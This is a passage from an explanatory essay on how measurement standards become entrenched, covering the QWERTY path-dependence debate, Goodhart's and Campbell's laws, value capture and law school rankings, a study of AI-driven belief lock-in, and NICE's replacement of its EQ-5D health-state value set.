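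David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He relied partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a later keyboard layout designed by August Dvorak. According to the Navy, retraining typists on Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse, and summarised their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and given 18 others more practice on QWERTY. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which made the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and, by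 one account, ran the experiment himself. In a later study for the US General Services Administration, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds on Dvorak's keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill who were also given extra training.

The study had only twenty typists, and it tested whether experienced typists should switch, not what a beginner should learn. Still, according to Puffert, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 6 per cent at most. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation that QWERTY won through the typing schools. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for the view that QWERTY's success was path dependent. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization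 of QWERTY*, reached the compatible conclusion that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. QWERTY is good evidence that an early standard can last for more than a century, but it does little to show that a much worse standard can hold off a better one.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis thought that much of the argument came from using one term for three different things. In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated them as follows:

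- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part his hair on the left may do so for life, and lose nothing by it.
- In second-degree path dependence, people make a reasonable choice with the knowledge they have, later discover that another would have been better, and find it costly to change.
- In third-degree path dependence, people end up with a worse outcome although a better one was known and feasible, either at the time of the choice or later.

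Only the third degree involves an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that markets often make such mistakes. In Arthur's example, B is better once it has more than 30 users. If people know the payoffs and expect many others to adopt B, they can all choose it from the start. If only B's owner knows, the owner can pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. An inferior technology can win by mistake only if somebody knows of a better one and fails to profit from that knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis knew of no convincing example. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts a laboratory experiment, published by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in 2009, in which no market stayed with an inferior product.

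The worry about value standards requires only second-degree path dependence. Suppose a government adopts a weight of 0.7 on autonomy after an honest consultation, and people later come to think that social ties matter more. The problem arises if the weight is costly to change, even if nobody was foolish or ignored a better option when choosing it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that cases of this kind are common.

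They would reply that such an outcome is not inefficient, because people are right to keep a standard if replacing it costs more than the change is worth. This is a sensible rule for keyboards, since typists broadly agree that speed, comfort and ease of learning are what matter. It is harder to apply to a standard for measuring values, because officials need a set of weights to value the replacement. If they use the existing weight of 0.7, a change that leads the government to pick Policy Q over Policy P will look like a loss of 1.3 points. If they use 0.3, it will look like a gain of 2.3. A government could therefore keep an entrenched standard on the basis of a cost-benefit test that uses the same disputed weight.

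Puffert points out that the three degrees also leave out who wins and who loses. In the first version of Arthur's model, A and B are equally good overall, so A's victory counts as harmless. But every later team that prefers B gets an intrinsic payoff of 8 instead of 10. If the two protocols embody different conceptions of the good, the losing side must live with policies chosen using a standard it rejects.

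People also cannot rely on the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis expect from markets. The owner of a better video recorder can sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later, but nobody owns the idea that social ties deserve more weight, and the people who would benefit from it may be too poor or too scattered to pay for a campaign. Most standards for measuring values fall outside private markets, and Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, limited their negative finding to those markets, adding that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

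A second-degree problem can become a third-degree one if people foresee it. A government that expects its citizens' views to change, and could with little effort make its standard easier to revise, would make an avoidable mistake if it did nothing.

### What holds measures in place

Some of the reasons keyboard layouts stay in use also apply to measures. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared organisations' information channels and codes to long-lasting equipment. A measurement protocol is such a code, and replacing it creates difficulties that have no close counterpart in the typewriter business.

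An early standard is hard to replace partly because a new one can interrupt a time series. Suppose a statistical agency has for 30 years published a national index with a weight of 0.7 on autonomy and 0.3 on social ties, and the country now scores 9 on autonomy and 4 on social ties. If the agency swaps the weights, the index drops from 7.5 to 5.5 although nobody's life has changed. The agency can recalculate the earlier figures if it kept both sets of scores. But if the new standard adds a question, the agency cannot go back and ask people how they felt 30 years ago. The old series also becomes more valuable with each year of data, so it is best to change the standard early, when there is the least evidence of what is wrong with it.

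A measure becomes harder to replace once laws and contracts refer to it. The US poverty line helps determine who qualifies for many public benefits. Suppose a law gives grants to cities that score below 7. With a weight of 0.7 on autonomy, a city with Policy P's scores gets 7.5 and no grant, while a city with Policy Q's scores gets 6.2 and receives one. With a weight of 0.3, the first city gets 5.5 and the second gets 7.8, so the grant goes to the first city instead. The second city will oppose the change whatever its residents think about autonomy. Private contracts can be even harder to alter, because one party may have paid for the terms. In Britain, payments on index-linked government bonds still follow the Retail Prices Index, which lost its status as a National Statistic in 2013.

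Legislators may want this rigidity. Liebowitz and Margolis mention the economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that people sometimes deliberately make redistributive arrangements hard to change, so that all sides keep to a political bargain. A formula that a new government could rewrite at will would do little to protect the weaker side.

Trained staff are a third source of entrenchment. Interviewers learn how to ask the questions, statisticians learn how to handle odd answers, and officials learn what counts as a high score. An analyst who has spent years with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire for scoring people's health, can't transfer all of that knowledge to another questionnaire. As with typewriters, retraining people may cost far more than replacing the forms and software. Governments also usually ask the people who know a measure best whether to replace it. Even if those people give honest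 advice, they may see the faults of an unfamiliar measure more readily than those of their own.

Researchers also entrench an established measure when they validate new measures by how well they correlate with it. Suppose an established questionnaire has a correlation of 0.7 with people's actual well-being, and a better one has a correlation of 0.9. If their errors are unrelated, the two questionnaires will correlate with each other at only 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. A slightly altered copy of the old questionnaire might correlate with it at 0.95. If the alterations add only random error, the copy's correlation with well-being is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. Reviewers cannot observe well-being directly, so they can compare only the 0.63 and the 0.95, and if they judge by agreement with the old questionnaire, they will prefer the copy.

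This example assumes that well-being is a single thing that both questionnaires try to measure. When people disagree about what should be measured, a new measure may be designed to give different results, as a protocol that gives autonomy a weight of 0.3 would be. Researchers who treat the difference as an error in the new protocol have already accepted the old conception of the good. They can reduce this problem by checking both measures against other evidence, such as health records or long interviews, but they still have to decide which evidence is relevant.

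### Where the model does not fit

In Arthur's model, adopters choose one technology, keep it, and gain nothing from people who chose the other. Users of measures often have more freedom, and can sometimes translate one standard into another, as travellers do with Fahrenheit and Celsius. Suppose users of a new protocol could convert A's results well enough to keep 90 per cent of the benefit of A's 231 adopters. That benefit would be worth 20.8 to them, so the new protocol would need an intrinsic payoff of just over 12.3, instead of 33.1, to win over a team that prefers A.

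Celsius converts exactly to Fahrenheit because both scales measure the same thing. A well-being total can't be converted from one set of weights to another, because different scores can produce the same total. If autonomy has a weight of 0.7 and a second dimension has 0.3, scores of 9 and 4 give a total of 7.5, and so do scores of 7.5 on both. When the weights are swapped, the first total falls to 5.5 and the second stays at 7.5. Recalculating totals with new weights takes minutes, but it requires the separate scores.

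People can also use two standards side by side. A survey can include two questionnaires, and a statistical agency can publish an old index and a new one together until users have a long enough series of both. This costs more and takes more of the respondents' time, but users don't have to choose only one standard, as they do in the model. Arthur accepted that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption level off. This seems likely for many measures, since a researcher who can already compare her results with 500 studies gains little from the 501st. Using both standards helps less when they give different answers and people need a single answer to make a decision.

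Finally, a government can replace a standard by decree. Arthur gave the example of an island where drivers have no rule about which side of the road to use. Once most of them keep to one side, no single driver can safely change, and a small payment to individuals would achieve nothing. But a government can order everyone to change on the same day, as Sweden did in 1967 when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. A legislature can replace an official index in a similar way, so users don't have to guess what others will do. A decree doesn't recover missing data or compensate the city that loses its grant. It also works only where somebody has the authority to issue one, as governments do for their own statistics. Nobody has that authority over the questionnaires that researchers around the world choose to use.

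## How a measure changes the people it measures

A measure is hard to replace when switching would lose data, laws refer to it and staff are trained to use it. This is true even if everyone's values stay the same, but often they change. People who know they are being scored may work towards the score, hide whatever lowers it, or come to care about it for its own sake. Social scientists call it reactivity when measuring people changes their behaviour. If people come to value what a standard scores, the standard can look more accurate every year, even though nobody has shown that it was right in the first place.

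### Five accounts of what changes

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical relation tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A high score then no longer indicates what it used to.

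The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in 1976 about the evaluation of social programmes. The more officials use an indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more people will corrupt it and distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's law therefore covers behaviour as well as scores. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about a 2026 book by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, has an example from New York. The city began to count arrests and closed cases to compare police precincts, and at first the numbers exposed corruption and bias. Officers then learned to raise their closure rate by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. The closure rate became a worse guide to good policing, as Goodhart's law predicts, and the policing itself got worse, which is the distortion Campbell described.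 Nguyen admits that he learned the story from *The Wire*, a television drama, so it illustrates the two laws but isn't evidence for them.

People, unlike quarks, often react to the names that experts give them, and the experts may then have to revise what they say about people of that kind. The philosopher of science Ian Hacking called this the looping effect. His best-known example of a kind of person changing is multiple personality. Early patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17, and clinicians had come to expect that many.

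The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a formula, published in 1973, for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Prices on the new options exchange in Chicago at first differed considerably from the formula. Traders then began to carry sheets of prices calculated with it, and market prices moved closer to its predictions, until the crash of 1987 made the fit worse again. MacKenzie used the term performativity for this process, in which using a description of the world makes the world more like the description. He also allowed for the opposite, in which using a description makes it less accurate.

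In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how values themselves can change. He says value capture happens when three conditions hold. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one. This version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. For example, a police officer whose values have been captured thinks good policing means closing cases, unlike an officer who manipulates the closure rate and may despise it.

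These processes have different effects on how well a measure seems to work.

| Notion | What changes | Effect on the fit between the measure and what it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | What the score indicates | Worse |
| Campbell's law | Behaviour, including the activity being monitored | Worse |
| Looping effect | The kind of person classified | Unstable, since people may change again |
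| Performativity | The world described | Usually better |
| Value capture | The value itself | Better, if people's own values are the test |

### American law schools and their rankings

All five can occur in one place. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to *US News & World Report*'s annual rankings. They drew on more than a hundred interviews with administrators and teachers, as well as observations at recruitment events, applicants' online discussions and admissions statistics. At the time, the magazine based 40 per cent of a school's score on its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges, and the rest on its selectivity, its graduates' employment and its resources.

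One of the two mechanisms Espeland and Sauder identified is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two schools are equally good, but small errors in the data put one of them ten places higher. Strong applicants choose the higher-ranked school, which raises its test scores. Academics who fill in the reputation survey know little about most of the nearly 200 schools, so they may rely on what they remember of earlier rankings. University leaders give more money to the school that is doing well. A few years later the two schools differ in quality, so the original ranking appears to have been right.

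The other mechanism is commensuration, which means expressing different qualities as amounts on a common scale. A school that trains lawyers for its own region and a school that trains legal scholars differ in kind, but on the magazine's list one is above the other. Readers then pay attention to the gap and stop noticing what the number leaves out. According to Nguyen, who draws on Espeland and Sauder's later book *Engines of Anxiety*, students used to read about a school's mission, talk to people and visit the school, and they had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most chose mainly by rank. Schools that kept to a distinctive mission, such as serving poor communities nearby, fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants.

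Goodhart's law fits the employment figures, because some schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs when the count was due. Campbell's law fits the wider changes in how schools worked. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, and tracking down graduates took time that careers advisers could have spent helping students. Some schools admitted students with weaker scores to part-time programmes, which the magazine left out of its averages until it closed the loophole. Performativity also fits, because the schools came to resemble the single national hierarchy that the magazine published.

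Hacking's looping effect fits less well because he was writing about kinds of people. The closest parallel is the "third-tier" school. That category hardly existed before the magazine printed it, and the staff and students of schools placed in it had to decide what the label implied about them.

The evidence for value capture comes mainly from the applicants. Nguyen accepts that the administrators may have kept their old values and given in to pressure. He thinks the applicants changed more deeply, since Espeland and Sauder found that most of them seemed to care about rank directly. This is plausible but hard to establish. Employers also look at rankings, so an applicant who only wanted a good job would often make the same choice as one who had come to care about rank for its own sake. People who discuss applications on a website may also talk about rank more than they think about it.

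In November 2022 Yale and Harvard announced that their law schools would stop supplying data to US News, and dozens of others followed. They complained that the ranking formula discouraged schools from giving aid to students in need and from paying graduates to do public-interest work. US News kept ranking every school, using publicly available data, but changed the formula. It reduced the weight on reputation from 40 to 25 per cent, put much more weight on employment and on passing the bar exam, and gave full credit for jobs funded by the schools. Yale came joint first in the next ranking. The protest shows that prominent users can get the content of a standard revised, but all law schools were still ranked on one scale. Schools could hardly have ended that by withdrawing while applicants and employers kept reading the list.

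### Nguyen's case against ready-made values

Nguyen accepts that everyone gets some values from family, friends and culture, but he objects to adopting them unaltered. A friend taught him to enjoy jazz, and he doesn't count this as value capture because he gradually developed his own tastes. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of moving up the difficulty scale and was miserable. He was much happier once he tried to climb elegantly instead. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people find out which values suit them by living with them and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. A person who adopts a metric unaltered stops making these adjustments.

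Institutions have good reason to make their metrics hard to adjust. In an example Nguyen takes from the historian Theodore Porter, the English once measured land in hides, each enough to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only local people could say how large it was. A family learns less about what land is worth to them from its size in acres, but a distant official can use that figure. A national index of human values has to be more like the acre. Every interviewer must ask the questions the same way, and no respondent can change the weight on autonomy because it doesn't suit her life.

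People find such numbers attractive anyway, sometimes even without a reward. Nguyen suggests that they trust information that is easy to take in, that a clear goal spares them difficult choices, and that a shared score helps them justify themselves to strangers. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry described how governments became determined to climb the United Nations' Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, although nothing concrete depended on their position. The committee behind the index had called it a gross oversimplification, but did so in a long report that few people read.

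Value capture can also be hard to detect by asking people what they value. In what Nguyen calls application capture, a person describes her values in the same words as before but uses a metric to decide whether she is living up to them. An academic may sincerely tell an interviewer that she cares about wisdom while she judges each article by its citations.

Many people adopt a simplified goal for good reasons. Someone who has trouble exercising may buy a Fitbit because she knows the step count will motivate her. Nguyen replies that she isn't captured if she treats the count as a proxy, checks from time to time whether it still serves her health, and drops it if it doesn't. If she knowingly lets the count replace health as her goal, he compares her consent to clicking "agree" on a software licence. She accepts the whole package without any control over its details, and choosing a value that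 fits her badly doesn't make it fit better. He doesn't say value capture is always wrong, and he is undecided about whether it violates autonomy.

This reply shows that consent doesn't remove the harm, but not how large the harm usually is. Someone who has little time for reflection, or whose own habits serve her badly, might do better with a simple public goal. Nguyen supports tailoring largely with Millgram's theory and examples such as his own climbing, which don't show how often people with tailored values fare better than people with standard ones.

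Helping to write the standard does not fully solve the problem either. Nguyen describes a campaign, slightly fictionalised from his own experience, to protect the humanities at his university. The departments agreed to push for 5 per cent more academic posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to ask for creative work, but no one could have tracked that over several years. He calls this value swamping. People help to write the shared goals, but only goals that everyone can understand and count survive. A government that consulted its citizens about a well-being index could expect the same. Nguyen thinks the loss is worth accepting for vaccination or carbon emissions, but much less so for fitness, music or family life. He therefore recommends "value federalism", with some values set for everyone and others left to small groups or individuals.

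In *The Score*, C. Thi Nguyen asks why scores are enjoyable in games and oppressive at work. Joshua Rothman, in a New Yorker article quoted by Penguin Random House, identifies the lesson as "the distinction between goals and purposes." A player's goal may be to win, while her purpose is to enjoy the struggle, and she can forget about winning when the game is over. But employees who ignore their targets may lose their jobs. 99% Invisible reports that Nguyen recommends redesigning a metric where possible, and keeping some distance from it where one can't abandon it. He had his own students design their grading system, and valued their argument about what grades are for more than the system they produced. He also observes that everyone counts deaths the same way but there is no shared way to count mental health, so people focus too much on things like deaths. The University of Utah One-U Responsible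 AI Initiative's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026) adds that AI systems trained on institutional data are likely to inherit these omissions. For instance, an algorithm that predicts student success from graduation rates won't account for curiosity.

### How a measure can confirm itself

Unlike a Fitbit, a standard for measuring human values is supposed to show what people value, so value capture can affect the evidence that people use to judge the standard.

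Suppose a statistical agency gives personal autonomy a weight of 0.7 when the public's average weight is 0.5. Ministers and journalists quote the resulting scores, and each year the public's weight moves towards the official one by a tenth of the remaining gap. After t years, the public's weight will be 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.9ᵗ. If the agency had chosen 0.3 instead, it would be 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9ᵗ.

| Years | Public's weight if the official weight is 0.7 | Public's weight if the official weight is 0.3 | Gap from the official weight in both cases |
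|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

At the start, a citizen with the average weight prefers Policy Q, which does better on social ties. With an official weight of 0.7 she comes to prefer Policy P within four years, and with an official weight of 0.3 she never does. After 20 years the agency could survey the public, find a gap of only 0.02 and announce that the survey had validated its weight. It would have found the same gap if it had started with 0.3, so the survey gives no reason to think that one weight is better than the other.

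The annual rate of a tenth is invented, and nobody knows the true rate for a well-being index. The gap would still close eventually with any steady movement towards the official weight. But some people might react against an official weight they dislike, and then the gap could grow.

Researchers can often detect Goodhart's law by checking a measure against independent evidence. If the police close more cases while surveys of victims show just as much crime, the closure rate probably no longer measures what it used to. For a contested weight, the main independent check is what people think after reflection, and value capture changes that too.

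After years of policies that favoured autonomy, the public might instead have learned that it matters more than they had supposed. The figures in the table can't rule this out, but a comparison between cities could help. If cities published different weights, and each city's residents moved towards their own city's weight, learning would be a poor explanation.

An economist who defines well-being as the satisfaction of preferences might say that 0.7 became the right weight once people came to hold it. On that view, 0.3 would have become right too, so a government could make almost any standard correct by publicising it for long enough. An official choosing between the two weights at the start therefore can't use this definition to decide.

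### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Chatbots might create a similar loop. Developers train them on what people write and which answers people prefer, and the answers may then change what people think. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cycle will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to correct. The paper defines lock-in as a set of ideas becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. This definition is stronger than Arthur's, but it doesn't involve powerful actors or millions of years.

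Their mathematical model has N − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement with some random error. Each person combines her own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, giving more weight to whichever seems more precise. The AI then pools everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result. People mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source. Its estimate already contains what they told it earlier, so they count their own evidence twice, become too confident, and pass the excess confidence back to the AI.

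Whether this feedback grows or fades depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth of its claimed precision. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of people. With 100 people and both levels of trust at 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, and one unit of confidence shrinks to about 0.015 after 20 trips. With both at 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and one unit grows to about 45. If the multiplier is below 1, the feedback fades, new measurements dominate, and the group approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the feedback grows exponentially while the evidence from new measurements grows only steadily, so the earliest errors stay in the shared belief. Qiu and colleagues prove that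 the group then has no chance of converging on the exact truth.

Their proof does not establish how far from the truth the group will end up. If people's errors are independent, the average of 100 people's first measurements is typically wrong by a tenth as much as one person's. A group that stuck with its first impression could therefore be almost right but far too sure of itself. It would do much worse if everybody had started with the same mistake, as they might after years of using the same measure. The proof's condition may also not hold for a chatbot with millions of users, because people tend to trust each source less as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues add that lock-in is countered by fact-checking and by abilities that AI systems acquire independently of people, but they leave open how these forces balance against those that cause it.

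The model assumes that there is a true value to find. There may be no such value when people disagree about how much weight to give autonomy, but the loop still amplifies early opinions simply because they came first.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy played a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert authority that read all the opinions and summarized them. The simulated people then revised their views based on how much the researchers had set them to trust the authority. Some reversed their position and others became more cautious. On all four topics, opinions became less diverse and finished near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the run about Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's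 legacy, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and had gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

Simple averaging would have left that group near the middle, so the shift to an extreme probably comes partly from how this language model summarises and revises opinions, which may not resemble how people do. The simulated people also received no new evidence from any other source. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which matters because a belief is locked in only if it survives contrary evidence.

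### Evidence from real conversations

For real-world evidence they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a website giving access to OpenAI's models. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. They also extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main analysis used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

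The diversity of users' messages was scored by picking pairs of concepts from them and finding the smallest branch of a concept tree that contained both. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. The scale is logarithmic, so in a tree of 5.4 million concepts, a pair whose smallest shared branch holds about 2,300 would score 0.5.

Qiu and colleagues found that the diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. In all three cases with enough data, the trend turned downwards on the main measure when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Two of these results held up reasonably well with other measures of diversity, but the result for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update was ambiguous.

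A further analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for who they were, the date, their language and how they used the site. All six measures of diversity fell after version updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. For those two, each update was associated with a drop of about 0.14 standard deviations, calculated by dividing the reported coefficients by the regression's residual standard deviation. The main measure fell by about 0.12 standard deviations per update (p = 0.07). These effects are small, and Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as "partially supporting" their hypothesis.

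Their method relies on most other influences changing smoothly, so that a sudden bend in the trend points to the new version. But a new version differs from the old one in more than its training data. If it was better at programming or refused more questions about politics, people might have immediately changed what they asked, without any feedback loop. GPT-4 was also missing from the site for about four months, and users may have split their tasks between the two models. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred.

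The measure has another weakness as a test of value lock-in, because it records which concepts people mention, not what they think about them. It would score a thousand users who discussed many topics and held identical views on all of them as more diverse than a thousand who disagreed fiercely about abortion.

Other experiments show more directly that chatbots can change people's minds, though not always toward entrenchment. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo talk with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also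 tended to make them less accurate. Both studies concern beliefs and political opinions, which may change more easily than values. Neither tested what happens when developers train new models on data from people whose views have shifted.

Recommendation systems are the closest precedent, and several studies found that they create echo chambers while others did not. Reviewers have not reached a firm conclusion. Qiu and colleagues want randomised trials, and suggest that researchers outside the AI companies could use a browser extension to alter the answers some people receive. Such a trial could show whether the answers narrow people's views. To test the rest of the loop, a developer would have to train one model on data from the affected users and another on data from a comparison group, then see whether their answers differ.

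## Health-state values: a survey of preferences that became a public rule

Britain already has a standard for turning the public's stated preferences into weights that guide public spending. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises treatments for the National Health Service in England. Until 2026 it scored patients' health with weights from a 1993 survey. NICE rejected one replacement before accepting another, and its reasons help show what keeps such a standard in place.

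### How an answer becomes a price

The EQ-5D questionnaire asks patients about five dimensions of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, introduced in 1990, has three levels for each dimension (no, some or extreme problems), which gives 243 (3⁵) health states. A five-level version, introduced in 2009, has 3,125. The answers describe a patient's health, but analysts need a value set to turn them into a number. The value set places every state on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

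Researchers usually get these values from the public with a method called the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to compare living for 10 years in a state of ill health and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. If she thinks 7 years in full health would be just as good as the 10 years in ill health, her value for the state is 7/10, or 0.7.

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year in full health or its equivalent, so analysts multiply the years a patient lives by the value of her health. Suppose a treatment costs £25,000 and raises the value of a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years. It gains 5 × 0.2, or 1 QALY. If a new value set puts the untreated state at 0.7, the same treatment gains 0.5 QALYs, and the cost per QALY doubles to £50,000. In April 2026 NICE raised its standard threshold from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The new value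 set would move the treatment from the bottom of the new range to well above it, although its price and its effect on patients have not changed.

The same revision favours treatments that extend life. Suppose a cancer drug costs £42,000 and gives patients two more years in the untreated state. If that state is valued at 0.6, the drug gains 1.2 QALYs at £35,000 each, and at 0.7 it gains 1.4 at £30,000 each. Higher values for ill health therefore make it more cost-effective to extend ill people's lives and less cost-effective to improve their health.

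### The 1993 survey and Dolan's formula

*Valuing health states* (Gudex, Dolan and colleagues, 1997) reports that the survey team interviewed 3,395 people at home for about an hour each, with a response rate of 64 per cent. Each person valued 15 of 45 health states, and the team interviewed 221 of them again about 10 weeks later. The sample matched the British population in age, sex, education, social class and region. But according to HERC, a health economics research centre at Oxford, it left out Northern Ireland and everyone living in institutions such as homes for the elderly. The "UK" values therefore excluded the views of many people likely to have experienced severe ill health.

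The age mix of the sample mattered because older and younger people valued health states differently. According to *Age and Utilities Issues for HTA* (2017), respondents aged 60 and over gave lower values than younger respondents to the most severe half or so of the states, and were more likely to rate severe states as worse than being dead.

The team could not ask about all 243 states. In 1997 the economist Paul Dolan, in *Modelling valuations for health states*, used the survey's values for 42 of them to fit a formula that predicts the rest. The formula starts from 1 and subtracts an amount for any departure from full health, an amount for each dimension depending on its severity, and a further amount if any dimension is at its worst level. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) gives this last deduction as 0.269, and it applies only once,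 however many dimensions are at their worst. If a patient's only extreme problem is pain, a drug that reduces it to "some" pain removes the 0.269 deduction and also shrinks the deduction for pain. If she is also extremely anxious, and stays so, the drug only shrinks the deduction for pain.

The deduction applies to 211 of the 243 states, and 210 of those have values below 0.5. Dolan chose the formula for ordinary statistical reasons: it was simple and fitted the answers well. The formula later affected how much the health service would pay to relieve severe pain, a question no respondent had answered.

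In 1995, before NICE existed, Dolan, Gudex and colleagues at York first published the values in *A social tariff for EuroQol*. Devlin (2010), citing NICE's 2008 methods guide, described them as the set that NICE routinely used. Companies had to use them in their main analysis, so a company whose drug did badly could not pick other weights.

### One replacement declined, another adopted

Patients' answers to the five-level questionnaire needed their own value set. Researchers at the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a London research organisation, and their colleagues produced one for England. Their paper, *Valuing Health-Related Quality of Life*, used the preferences of 996 people. According to *An EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England*, the health department and the EuroQol Research Foundation, which owns the questionnaire, paid for the work.

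NICE declined to use the study's results. A publicly funded research unit and four independent experts had reviewed the study, and NICE said they had raised concerns about the quality and reliability of the data and about the statistical modelling. The study was one of the first of its kind, and researchers had since improved the international protocol. The study team rejected the criticisms and published a defence. *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L*, by NICE and the Department of Health and Social Care, noted this disagreement and warned that a new survey would take a lot of time and money. NICE still decided to support a new survey in October 2019.

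*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports values for 102 health states, obtained by interviewing 1,200 adults from all four nations of the UK, 1,102 of them by video. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a society of health economists, dates the interviews to January–September 2023. Independent reviewers checked the data at five points. According to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, the weights for anxiety or depression and for usual activities are relatively higher than before, while those for mobility and self-care are lower. Pain still has the largest weight. OHE cautions that the new questionnaire and interview method may explain part of the difference, rather than a change in what people want.

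NICE consulted on the new values in April 2026 and confirmed on 27 August that it would adopt them, as Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the drug industry's trade body.

The average value across all possible states is 0.322 in the new set and 0.137 in the old one. To see what effect this difference would have, Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 decisions from 37 appraisals that NICE published between 2016 and 2024. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) summarises their results.

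| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other medicines that extend life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other medicines that don't extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The last row includes treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. A typical medicine in this group that used to cost £25,000 per QALY would now cost almost £40,000. NICE replies that the sample was small and that most of these medicines gained very few QALYs, so a small price cut could greatly reduce their cost per QALY. It expects no significant harm to patients' access, based partly on confidential price data that outsiders can't check. The trade body reviewed 71 appraisals and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines, though its members have a financial interest in the outcome.

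NICE proposed to use the new values only for evaluations that start after it updates its manuals, and it will not reopen old recommendations just because the values have changed. Decisions based on the 1993 preferences may therefore stay in force for years.

### Whose preferences, and what they are about

NICE requires values from a representative sample of the public. The usual argument is that the public pays for the health service and that any member of it might fall ill. People who don't know which illness they will get also have less reason to favour one group of patients. But most members of the public have to guess what an illness is like. Patients often rate their own condition higher than outsiders do, partly because they have adapted to it. Supporters of using the public's values reply that some patients adapt by expecting less from life, which the health service shouldn't mistake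 for good health.

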